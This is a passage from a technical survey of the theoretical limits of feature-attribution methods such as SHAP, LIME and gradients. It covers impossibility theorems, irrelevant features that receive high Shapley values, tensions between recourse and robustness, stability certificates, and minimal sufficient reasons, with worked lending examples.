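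Conditional SHAP can also reduce the differences between models' attributions, as it did for the lender's old and new models. Suppose salary and bonus are normally distributed in standardised units, with a correlation of 0.9, and an applicant is one unit above average on both. One model returns salary and the other returns bonus. Their marginal attributions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but their conditional attributions are $(0.55,\,0.45)$ and $(0.45,\,0.55)$. The ranking still flips, as Caraker and colleagues' theorem for conditional SHAP allows, but the gap between the two features is small enough to treat as a near tie. They report that switching to another kind of SHAP didn't help for features with equal effects. However, they tested the standard software's "interventional" mode, which they acknowledge doesn't exactly implement conditional SHAP, so their experiment doesn't show whether the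 conditional version would have helped.

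## What exactly computed Shapley values cannot establish

Suppose a lender and an applicant agree on the classifier and the reference data, and the software computes the Shapley values exactly. Even then, a positive attribution for income doesn't imply that earning a little more would raise the applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a wide range of models, nobody can reliably tell from SHAP values alone whether such a change would raise the score.

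### SHAP values and small changes to the input

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near her current income, and the alternative that it falls. She sees only the attributions for her own application and uses them to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. The test's specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures, so each is the lowest probability over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

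$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time does equally well, with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

An example with one feature shows why. The reference data contain two points, 0 and 1. The model outputs a raw score, which, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. The score is 0 at both reference points and 1 at the input, 0.5. With only one feature, local accuracy requires the attribution to equal the input's score minus the average reference score, which is $1-0=1$. Here are three models that fit this description.

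| How the score changes between 0 and 1 | At the input of 0.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at 0.6, then falls to 0 | rising | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1.2 at 0.4, then falls to 0 | falling | 1 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 at 0.4, stays there until 0.6, then falls to 0 | flat | 1 |

The applicant sees an attribution of 1 in every case. If she then rejects "rising" with probability $q$, her specificity is at most $1-q$ and her sensitivity at most $q$. Knowing her own score wouldn't help, because all three models give her the same score.

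Models that are identical near the input can also have different attributions. If the flat model scored 1 instead of 0 at both reference points, the attribution would fall from 1 to 0, although the scores near 0.5 would be unchanged. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that a feature is unimportant either. If the score is $2x$, the average reference score is 1 and the attribution at 0.5 is 0, yet raising the feature by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

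### The theorem's assumptions

The theorem covers every attribution method that has local accuracy and linearity. For a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, linearity requires each feature's attribution to depend only on its own function. The proof can therefore take one-feature models like those in the table and add any number of features that the models ignore, without changing the original feature's attribution. The marginal version of SHAP has both properties, so Caraker and colleagues misread the theorem when they cite it as proof that the two cannot coexist.

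Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but haven't proved one. The one-feature example applies to both versions, because they differ only when there are other features to fill in.

Some of the reference data must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as it nearly always does. The main assumption is that the user cannot rule out models that behave in either of the hypothesised ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks with the usual piecewise-linear units can represent such functions.

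A classifier that outputs probabilities doesn't strictly satisfy this assumption, because a straight line may leave the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the scores in the table were probabilities, a score of 1 would be the maximum, so the score couldn't be rising at the input. Halving every score restores the ambiguity, and the attribution is then 0.5 in each case. Decision trees don't satisfy the assumption either, since their scores change in steps. But the same problem arises, because a tree's score can step up or down at 0.55 without affecting the attribution at 0.5.

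Someone who knows more about the model can do better than guessing. If the model is linear, dividing income's attribution by the difference between the applicant's income and the average gives the exact slope. Comparing explanations of several inputs can also help. In the one-feature example, the attribution changes between 0.5 and 0.51 by exactly as much as the score does, but querying the model at both points would give that change without SHAP.

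The theorem also doesn't establish how often users would go wrong with typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues study the simple family $f(x)=ax^n-x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that if the average of $x^n$ over the reference data is between 0.5 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. Their proof also assumes that the average reference value is 0, a condition missing from their stated result. Without it, the share can be much smaller. With $n=2$ and reference points at −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ for 31% of models. If both reference points are at 0.8, the average of $x^2$ is the same, but the signs differ for only 2%.

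### Experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test inputs for each. One task was to decide whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and the other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

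SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not reliably. On the images, every method was comparable to guessing.

The result for the direction task is less surprising than it sounds. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that increasing a feature would raise the output whenever its attribution exceeded a threshold. Because SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, this rule would do no better than chance even on a linear model whose features are spread symmetrically around their averages. Dividing each attribution by the feature's difference from its average, as Ragodos and colleagues suggest, would fix this for linear models, but Bilodeau and colleagues didn't try it. Their experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values,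 but weaker evidence about how much a more careful reader could learn from them. They also estimated the SHAP values by sampling, so some of the errors may come from the estimates.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model to answer it. To find out whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's score, the lender can change the income on her application and run the classifier again.

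They give a guarantee for one such question, which is whether increasing a feature by up to $\delta$ ever raises the score by at least $\varepsilon$. The score must not be able to change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature. The test queries $n$ random points in the range and reports an effect if any of them raises the score. If no increase in the range raises the score, the test never reports an effect. According to the theorem, it detects a real one with a probability of at least

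$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

This formula is slightly too optimistic. The factor of 2 comes from counting points on both sides of the score's peak, but a peak at the end of the range has points on only one side, so in the worst case the factor should be 1. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, a 90% chance of detection then takes 11 queries instead of 5.

The mistake matters much more when the user changes several features together, because the formula raises the fraction to the power of the number of features. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of such effects. The corrected formula gives about 22 million. A regular grid needs far fewer queries than random points. Three evenly spaced values per feature are close enough together to catch every effect of this size, so ten features need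 $3^{10}=59{,}049$ queries.

All these numbers depend on knowing $L$. If the score can change arbitrarily fast, it could have a narrow spike between any two queries.

### Irrelevant features with large scores

A rejected applicant may also want to know which features were needed to reach the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can be misleading about this too. A set of feature values is sufficient if it fixes the prediction whatever the other features are, and minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

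One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and can be read as a lending rule that approves employed applicants with a good payment record and unemployed applicants with good savings. Suppose the rule rejects an employed applicant with a bad payment record and good savings. Her savings are irrelevant, because the rule rejects every employed applicant with a bad record. They still get a Shapley value of 1/8 if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common in the reference data, because some of SHAP's mixtures take their employment status from an unemployed applicant, for whom savings matter.

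A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. For an employed applicant with a good record and good savings, employment is relevant because being employed with a good record is enough for approval. But employment's positive and negative contributions cancel out, so its Shapley value is 0.

An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. Suppose a bank's classifier flags an account for review if it has made a foreign payment, unless the owner has passed all three identity checks. One account has made a foreign payment, but its owner has passed all three checks. The payment is irrelevant because the classifier wouldn't flag this account with or without it.

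To calculate the payment's Shapley value, we assume that all 16 kinds of account are equally common in the reference data. If we put the payment and the three checks in a random order, the payment is equally likely to come after zero, one, two or three of the checks.

| Checks already known | Expected score without the payment | Expected score with the payment | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/16 | 7/8 | 7/16 |
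| 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payment's average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is 17/64, or about 0.27. Each check gets −15/64, or about −0.23, so the payment ranks first by absolute size even though it is irrelevant. With ten checks instead of three, the payment would get about 0.41 and each check only about −0.09.

Huang and Marques-Silva found similar cases by searching through classifiers with three or four yes-or-no features, and describe the problems as "not at all uncommon". *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives a more general proof, building such cases from smaller logical functions. Switching between marginal and conditional SHAP wouldn't help in the bank example, because the features are independent and so both versions give the same values. The bank's classifier also uses foreign payments, whereas the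 classifier in Janzing and colleagues' copied-feature example ignored the copy.

#### Do Shapley values answer a different question?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to identify relevant features. The average account scores 7/16, while this one scores 0. The foreign payment makes the account look riskier than average, and the three checks, which add up to −0.70, outweigh it. This fairly describes how the account compares with others, and it misleads only someone who concludes from it that the decision depended on the payment.

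Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that some explainers aim to rank features by importance, not to select the relevant ones. But they argue that researchers have promoted Shapley values by promising that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. Whether the payment has any influence depends on which accounts one considers, because it makes a difference to all accounts except those that have passed every check.

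Relevance is also a crude standard, because it does not distinguish features that often matter from those that hardly ever do. Suppose a classifier with 20 yes-or-no features rejects only applicants who fail all 20. For an applicant who passes all 20, each feature is relevant, although the classifier rejects only one of more than a million possible combinations.

#### Corrected scores

Huang and Marques-Silva propose scoring features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight on smaller sets. The bank account has only one such set, which contains the three checks, so the checks would score equally and the payment would score zero.

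Another correction keeps the Shapley formula but uses a value function that is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. For the bank account, each check then gets 1/3 and the payment gets 0. For the employed applicant with a good payment record and good savings, the payment record gets 2/3, while employment and savings get 1/6 each.

Both corrections always give irrelevant features a score of zero, but the corrected scores no longer have local accuracy. The scores are also hard to compute, partly because the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any correction that gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features is unlikely to be fast to compute in general. This holds even for some logical classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

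### Advice on changing a decision

Many people want an explanation because they hope to change the decision, and researchers call advice on how to do this recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for every attribution method, including SHAP, there is some model for which it cannot both provide recourse and give similar people similar explanations. The theorem does not rule out a method doing both for other models.

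Attributions can be read as directions, where a positive number means "increase this feature" and a negative one means "decrease it". Suppose a person can change her features by a total distance of at most $\delta$. If some change within that distance would get her the result she wants, the attributions are required to point towards such a change. Their size doesn't matter, but they can't all be zero. Robustness here requires only that the attributions change continuously as the input changes, however steeply. This is much weaker than the limits on the rate of change in earlier guarantees.

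For example, suppose an insurer scores drivers by the square of the number of hours between their departure and 5 p.m., the peak of rush hour. A driver can shift her departure by up to an hour and wants to gain at least 0.5 points. If she now leaves before 4:45, she must leave earlier to gain enough, and if she leaves after 5:15, she must leave later. Between those times, either change works. To indicate the right direction, the attribution must therefore be negative before 4:45 and positive after 5:15. If it changes continuously, it must be zero at some time in between, and a driver who leaves then gets no advice, even though she could gain enough by leaving either earlier or later.

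SmoothGrad fails only at 5 p.m. in this example, but SHAP does much worse. With departure time as the only feature, SHAP gives drivers who leave at 4 p.m. and 6 p.m. the same attribution because they have the same score, so that attribution can't correctly show both drivers whether to leave earlier or later.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that rejects profile photographs with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected photograph, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave every pixel the same value. Brightening or darkening every pixel by the same amount wouldn't change the contrast, but darkening only the background could have got the photograph accepted.

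The theorem holds for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, provided that some pair of outputs meets the goal, the goal is not already met without a change, and there is room to move further than $\delta$. For any such goal, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem to be common in practice, because it can arise whenever people on either side of some point need opposite advice.

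There are exceptions. Suppose the goal is approval, and applicants can change their features in any direction. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the direction to the nearest approved input changes continuously with the applicant's features. The approved region of any linear classifier is convex. But if a lender approves anyone with either a high income or a high payment rating, two nearly identical rejected applicants may have different nearest routes to approval, one through income and the other through payment rating.

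Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness if they had to choose. They also suggest offering every direction that works instead of choosing one. The driver who leaves at 5 p.m. would then learn that she can leave either earlier or later. The explanation could also use a different feature, such as the time between departure and the rush hour, which every driver should increase.

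### When explanations narrow down the possible models

A user can learn much more from SHAP values if she already knows that the model is simple. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when an explanation adds to such knowledge. The user starts with a class of models that might include the real one. When she learns the prediction for her input, she can rule out models that predict something else. The explanation then lets her rule out the remaining models whose explanations would differ.

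Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the Rademacher complexity of the remaining models. This quantity measures how well the models in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on $n$ random inputs. The condition is

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ contains the models that agree with the prediction, and $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains those that also agree with the explanation.

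Suppose the user knows that the score is a linear function of one feature, which ranges from 0 to 1, that the slope is between −1 and 1, and that the score is 0.5 when the feature is 0.5. Many lines fit these facts, and the complexity of this set of lines is 0.25 for $n=1$ and uniformly distributed inputs. If she then learns the gradient, only one line remains and the complexity falls to 0.

If the score can deviate from a straight line by up to 0.001, the gradient at 0.5 no longer reveals the overall slope, because it might belong to a tiny, steep ripple. Any model that fits the prediction can match the observed gradient with a small enough ripple at 0.5, without changing its scores at the random inputs, so the gradient is uninformative even though every model in the class is almost linear.

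Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. They become informative if the user knows that the model's gradient is small and can't change too quickly. Bilodeau and colleagues overlooked this requirement when they claimed that gradients can perfectly identify whether small enough changes to the input matter. In their proof, how small the changes must be depends on the model, so a user who doesn't know a limit on how quickly the gradient can change can't tell when to trust the gradient.

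Exact SHAP values are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Because of local accuracy, SHAP values always reveal the model's average score. But a tree of unlimited depth can give each of the $n$ random inputs its own tiny leaf, with whatever score best matches the random label, and still have almost any average. A shallow tree has too few leaves to do this.

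These results are narrower than the paper's title, because they cover only particular explanation methods and classes of models. The definition of "informative" also ignores how likely each model is. Someone who knows that training rarely produces tiny ripples can learn something from a gradient, even if she can't rule the ripples out. But even a small reduction in complexity counts as informative, so an explanation can meet the definition and still be of little use.

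Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could make explanations more informative by disclosing how smooth or simple the model is, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. They doubt that current post-hoc explanations without such additions could satisfy Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Their theorems support this view when the public knows almost nothing about the model. A lender that uses a single shallow decision tree could make its SHAP values informative just by disclosing the tree's depth, though it could also publish the whole tree.

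## Certifying that a prediction survives added features

Many people look only at the top of an attribution list and ignore the scores. If we select, say, the top 25% of features, anyone who can query the classifier can test that selection. The test hides the other features, usually by setting them to zero, and runs the classifier on the selected ones. It then reveals up to $r$ hidden features and checks whether the prediction changes.

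Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, give an example in which adding three features changes a classifier's prediction. A Vision Transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches, classified a photograph as a loggerhead sea turtle. Its prediction stayed the same when it was given only the patches that LIME had selected, but changed to "coral reef" when the researchers revealed three more.

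The extra patches may have contained real evidence of a reef. But the network classified the whole photograph as a sea turtle, so other hidden patches must have shifted the prediction back to sea turtle. LIME's selection left out evidence that the network needed to keep its prediction.

### Hard stability

Let $\alpha$ be a list with a 1 for each visible feature and a 0 for each hidden one, and let $x\odot\alpha$ be the input with the hidden features set to zero. The selection $\alpha$ has hard stability with radius $r$ if

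$$\operatorname{class} f(x\odot\alpha')=\operatorname{class} f(x\odot\alpha)$$

for every $\alpha'$ that adds at most $r$ features to $\alpha$. LIME's selection for the sea turtle has this property up to a radius of 2.

Checking hard stability directly soon becomes impractical. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 147 ways to reveal one patch, 529,543 ways to reveal up to three, and about $10^{15}$ ways to reveal up to ten.

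The definition compares the prediction after features are added with the prediction for the selection alone, which may differ from the prediction for the whole input. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are good on all 20 features, and a hidden feature counts as bad. For an approved applicant, any selection of five features leads to a rejection, and so does revealing up to 14 more. The selection therefore has hard stability with a radius of 14, even though the lender approved the applicant. A useful test must also check that the selection reproduces the original prediction, a property called consistency.

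### Multiplicative smoothing

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) avoids checking every addition by changing the classifier. The method makes many copies of the input, and in each copy it keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$ and hides the rest. The smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's class probabilities over these copies.

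Revealing $r$ more features can affect a copy only if the random masking keeps at least one of them, which happens in at most a fraction $\lambda r$ of the copies. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the average for any class can change by at most $\lambda r$. This is a Lipschitz bound like those for attribution scores, but its constant is $\lambda$ regardless of the network's complexity.

In the worst case, the leading class loses $\lambda r$ and the runner-up gains the same amount. If their probabilities for the selection are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the certified radius is

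$$r_{\text{cert}}=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1/8$ and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is 2.4, so no addition of one or two features can change the prediction.

Averaging over every possible mask for 64 patches would take $2^{64}$ copies. But the proof only requires each patch to appear in a fraction $\lambda$ of the copies, and the patches don't have to be masked independently. Xue and colleagues construct 64 masks that satisfy this exactly, so 64 runs of the network give the smoothed classifier's exact output and the certificate has no sampling error.

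The gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the radius can't exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. To certify even one extra feature, the smoothing must hide at least half of all features on average. Xue and colleagues would ideally like the prediction to stay the same whichever features are added to the selection, up to the full input. They show that it is enough to certify adding up to half of the unselected features to the selection and removing up to half of them from the full input. With 16 of 64 patches selected, this requires a radius of 24, and therefore a $\lambda$ of at most 1/48. The network would then receive, on average, just over one patch of the full image.

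#### A certificate for a different classifier

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which may make different decisions from the original. Suppose the lender approves only applicants with a good income and a good payment record, and features are masked independently with $\lambda=0.5$. If an applicant has both, only a quarter of her masked copies keep both features, so her probability of approval is 0.25 and the smoothed classifier rejects her.

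If the selection contains only income, every copy leads to a rejection, so the certified radius is 1. As the certificate guarantees, revealing her payment record doesn't change the decision of the smoothed classifier, which never approves anyone. But revealing the record does change the original classifier's decision.

Real networks lose accuracy too. An early draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* gives these figures for photographs from ImageNet and for tweets that each express one of four emotions. RoBERTa is a language model.

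| Probability of keeping a feature | Largest possible certified radius | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Fine-tuning a network on masked inputs, as Xue and colleagues did, may reduce this loss. They describe the drop in accuracy as small, but it was noticeably larger for ResNet50 than for the Vision Transformer or RoBERTa.

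The certified radii were also small. Xue and colleagues used SHAP to select the top quarter of the patches in each of 2,000 photographs and smoothed the Vision Transformer with $\lambda=1/8$. According to their post on the DebugML blog, about 20% of the selections were consistent and had a certified radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so unless they rounded the radii down to whole patches, some of these certificates may not cover even one extra patch.

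One reason is that smoothing also hides parts of the selection. With 16 patches selected and $\lambda=1/8$, the network receives two patches on average, which makes a confident prediction difficult.

The certificates also seem to be very cautious. In a separate test on 250 photographs, Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the prediction, and often found none at radii up to half of the image. A failed search doesn't prove that no such addition exists, but these radii are much larger than the certified ones.

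### Soft stability

Jin and colleagues keep the original classifier and ask a weaker question, which is how often the prediction survives. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged:

$$\tau_r=P_{\alpha'}\bigl(\operatorname{class} f(x\odot\alpha')=\operatorname{class} f(x\odot\alpha)\bigr),$$

where every possible $\alpha'$, including $\alpha$ itself, is equally likely. Hard stability is the special case $\tau_r=1$.

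To estimate the stability rate, their algorithm draws $N$ additions at random, runs the classifier on each and counts how many leave the prediction unchanged. Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the sample size for estimating Shapley values, guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

An error of 0.1 with a failure probability of 0.1 requires 150 samples, and reducing the error to 0.01 raises this to about 15,000. The number of samples doesn't depend on the classifier, the radius or the number of features.

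A second version of the algorithm aims at hard stability and needs fewer samples. If more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the additions change the prediction, the probability that $N$ random additions all miss them is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, the algorithm needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 22 samples when both tolerances are 0.1. The selection passes only if all 22 predictions agree.

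Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it allows up to 10% of additions to change the prediction. The failure probability limits the chance that a selection with too many exceptions will pass, not the chance that a selection that has passed has too many exceptions. If every selection had a stability rate of 0.89, about 8% would pass the test with 22 samples, and all of those certificates would be wrong.

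For a radius of 1, sampling isn't worthwhile on these images, because trying all 147 hidden patches takes fewer queries than 150 random samples and gives an exact answer.

#### Exceptions that the average can hide

Suppose revealing one of the 147 hidden patches always changes the prediction, whether it is revealed alone or with others. Only about 2% of additions of up to three patches include it, so the stability rate is about 98%. A test that samples 22 additions would miss the patch 64% of the time, and one that samples 150 would miss it about 5% of the time.

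The early draft may contain a real example. It describes a SHAP selection for a photograph of a cardoon, a relative of the artichoke, as unstable. After a small addition to the selection, the network gives "artichoke" 50.19% and "cardoon" 49.74%. The draft then demonstrates the sampling algorithm on what seems to be the same photograph, where 96.7% of the random additions of up to four patches leave the prediction unchanged.

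A high stability rate is still useful to someone who expects the extra features to be roughly random, but less so if an adversary can choose them or if some hidden features matter much more than others. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't protect against an adversary and may be insufficient when the stakes are high.

The radius can also be misleading, because most of the possible additions within it are large. With 147 hidden patches and a radius of 3, about 98% of the additions contain exactly three patches, so the stability rate barely reflects the effect of revealing only one. Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of computing a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest.

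At very large radii, the opposite happens. Among all the ways to add *up to* 100 of 147 patches, the average addition contains about 74, or 38% of the image, whereas Jin and colleagues say that a change of 100 patches affects over half of it. Increasing the radius from 100 to 147 would hardly change the stability rate.

### Experiments with LIME and SHAP

Jin and colleagues tested soft stability on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. They used a Vision Transformer and two ResNets for the photographs and RoBERTa for the tweets, where each word or word fragment was a feature. They compared LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and MFABA (another gradient-based method) with random selections, always keeping the top 25% of features and drawing 150 samples.

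On the photographs, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every method did better than random selection. On the tweets, the methods were harder to distinguish. Short tweets have few hidden words, so Jin and colleagues repeated the last available stability rate for them at larger radii. This makes the text results at those radii less informative than they look.

For one photograph, DebugML reports that LIME and SHAP selected many of the same patches, but the stability rate at a radius of 2 was 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP. A sampling error of 0.1 in each estimate couldn't explain this difference. Selections that look similar can therefore differ considerably in stability, though one photograph isn't enough to show which method is more stable in general.

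Xue and colleagues compared the methods by how many features each needed to select. They added features in order of attribution until the smoothed classifier gave the original prediction and they could certify a radius of 1, both for adding features to the selection and for removing them from the full input. On 250 inputs per network, SHAP tended to need the fewest features and simple gradients the most. They didn't consider the result decisive, because many of the differences were small.

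Jin and colleagues conclude that soft stability certifies more than smoothing because it gives informative results at radii where smoothing can guarantee nothing. Soft stability does work at larger radii, but it provides a different kind of guarantee. A smoothing certificate with a radius of 2 means that adding any one or two features will not change the prediction, while a stability rate of 90% at a radius of 50 does not guarantee this for any particular addition. For RoBERTa, smoothing was sometimes competitive at small radii, but only when it hid seven-eighths of the words.

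### Mild smoothing

Smoothing may also help soft stability. Jin and colleagues tested smoothing that keeps each feature with a probability of at least one half, which is too mild for a useful hard certificate. They used random selections from 200 photographs and 200 longer tweets, and averaged over 32 masked copies. Stability rates generally rose, most clearly for the ResNets. At $\lambda=0.5$, though, the effect on accuracy is not mild, since the Vision Transformer's error rate in the earlier table rises from 10.7% to 19.1%.

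To explain the improvement, they split the classifier's output into contributions from single features, pairs and larger groups. Each group contributes only when all its members are visible. Smoothing multiplies the contribution of a group of $k$ features by $\lambda^k$, so it weakens large groups the most. Their theorem states that if the analysis guarantees a stability rate of at least $1-Q/\gamma$ for the original classifier, it guarantees at least

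$$1-\frac{\lambda Q}{\gamma}$$

for the smoothed one. Here $Q$ measures the contributions that added features can bring in, and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary.

The formula for $Q$ leaves out groups that combine an added feature with one already in the selection. In the two-feature lender, the only contribution comes from income and payment record together. If the selection contains only income, the formula gives $Q=0$, which implies a stability rate of 1. The true rate is 0.5, since adding nothing keeps the rejection and adding the payment record reverses it. Including the missing groups would repair the theorem, because smoothing shrinks their contributions as well.

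Even the repaired theorem only improves a lower bound, and it assumes that smoothing doesn't bring the prediction closer to the decision boundary. For the same lender, smoothing with $\lambda=0.8$ gives the good applicant a score of 0.64. She is still approved, and the stability rate stays at 0.5. With $\lambda=0.7$, her score is 0.49 and the stability rate rises to 1, because the smoothed classifier rejects everyone.

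### Masked inputs and competing selections

Both kinds of certificate depend on how the classifier treats inputs with most of their features hidden. A photograph with three-quarters of its patches blacked out is unlike anything most networks process in normal use, so if the prediction changes when more patches appear, the cause may be the shapes left by the masking. In a table of loan applications, zero may be a real value, so hiding a debt by setting it to zero makes the applicant look better. Jin and colleagues note that their results depend on the masking method and the selection cutoff, and that they tried only square patches and a cutoff of the top 25%.

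A classifier's owner could also exploit the masking. Slack and colleagues' classifier decides real cases by race but applies a harmless rule to records that look artificial. If it recognised every masked record, the decoy feature alone would be a stable selection until the last hidden feature was revealed. Smoothing would not prevent this, because it also relies on masked records.

A stable selection of features isn't necessarily concise. Selecting every feature is stable because none remain to be added, and adding an irrelevant feature to a stable selection usually leaves it stable. Xue and colleagues' procedure follows the explainer's ranking and stops as soon as a selection passes the stability test, so it may miss a smaller selection that would also pass.

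A prediction may also have several small stable selections. If a lender approves anyone with either a good income or a good payment record, and an applicant has both, each feature is a stable selection by itself. Reporting only one gives a correct but incomplete explanation, and the certificate provides no reason to prefer one over the other.

Revealing a feature tests only its value in this input. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a good income unless they have a past default, and hiding the default field sets it to "none". For an applicant with a good income and no default, income is a stable selection, because the default field is "none" whether it is hidden or revealed. But an applicant with the same income and a past default would be rejected. To rule out such cases, a proof has to cover every value that the remaining features could take.

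## Proving which features are sufficient for a prediction

Researchers call a set of features $S$ a sufficient reason if it fixes the prediction for the input $x$ whatever values the other features take:

$$f(x_S,\,z_{\bar S})=f(x)\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in the domain}.$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the others take theirs from $z$. The domain is the set of inputs the proof covers, usually every combination of allowed values.

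All the features together are always sufficient for a prediction, so researchers look for minimal reasons, sets of features that stop being sufficient if any one is removed. They also call these abductive explanations or prime-implicant explanations.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a good income and a good payment record. One applicant has a good income and payment record but no guarantor. To find a minimal reason for the approval, we let one feature at a time take any value and check whether the decision can change.

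1. If we free income, it could be bad, and the lender would reject her. Income stays in the reason.
2. If we free the payment record instead, the same thing happens, so it stays too.
3. If we free the guarantor, the lender approves her with or without one, so we leave this feature out.

Her income and payment record are therefore a minimal sufficient reason. One pass through the features is enough. Freeing more features only adds inputs on which the decision might change, so a feature that couldn't be freed early in the pass can't be freed later.

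If she also has a guarantor, the reason we find depends on the order in which we test the features. If we start with income, we can free both income and the payment record, because the guarantor is enough for approval, so the reason is the guarantor alone. If we start with the guarantor, we can free it but must then keep the other two. Both reasons are minimal, although one contains two features and the other only one.

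### From decision diagrams to solvers

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) computed minimal reasons for the decisions of classifiers that calculate a probability and compare it with a threshold. One of their examples is a naive Bayes classifier that decides on university admission from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It multiplies the odds of admission by a separate factor for each feature.

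For an applicant with all four features, the odds are about 339 to 1, and the classifier admits anyone whose odds are at least even. Her odds would fall by a factor of 3.8 if she failed the exam, 9.3 if she had applied before, 216 if she lacked work experience and 262 if she had poor grades. She can therefore lose both the exam and her first-time status and still have odds of almost 10 to 1, so work experience and good grades are sufficient for admission. She could instead lose either work experience or good grades, but nothing else, so the three remaining features in each case form another minimal reason.

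Shih and colleagues find these reasons by converting the classifier into a decision diagram, which resembles a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The diagram makes the same decision as the classifier for every input, and an algorithm can extract all the minimal reasons from it. They applied this method to a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 minimal reasons, the shortest of which contained nine of the 16 votes. The main drawback is the diagram's size. For naive Bayes with yes-or-no features, the worst-case limit on its size doubles with every two features added.

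In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) write the classifier as a set of constraints instead of building a diagram of the whole classifier. They then free one feature at a time, as in the loan example. At each step, a solver looks for an input that keeps the remaining values but gets a different prediction. They keep the feature if the solver finds such an input, and drop it if the solver proves that none exists.

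Most units in the neural networks they studied output $\max(a,0)$, where $a$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. The constraints for such a unit are

$$a=y-s,\qquad y\ge 0,\quad s\ge 0,\qquad y=0\ \text{ or }\ s=0,$$

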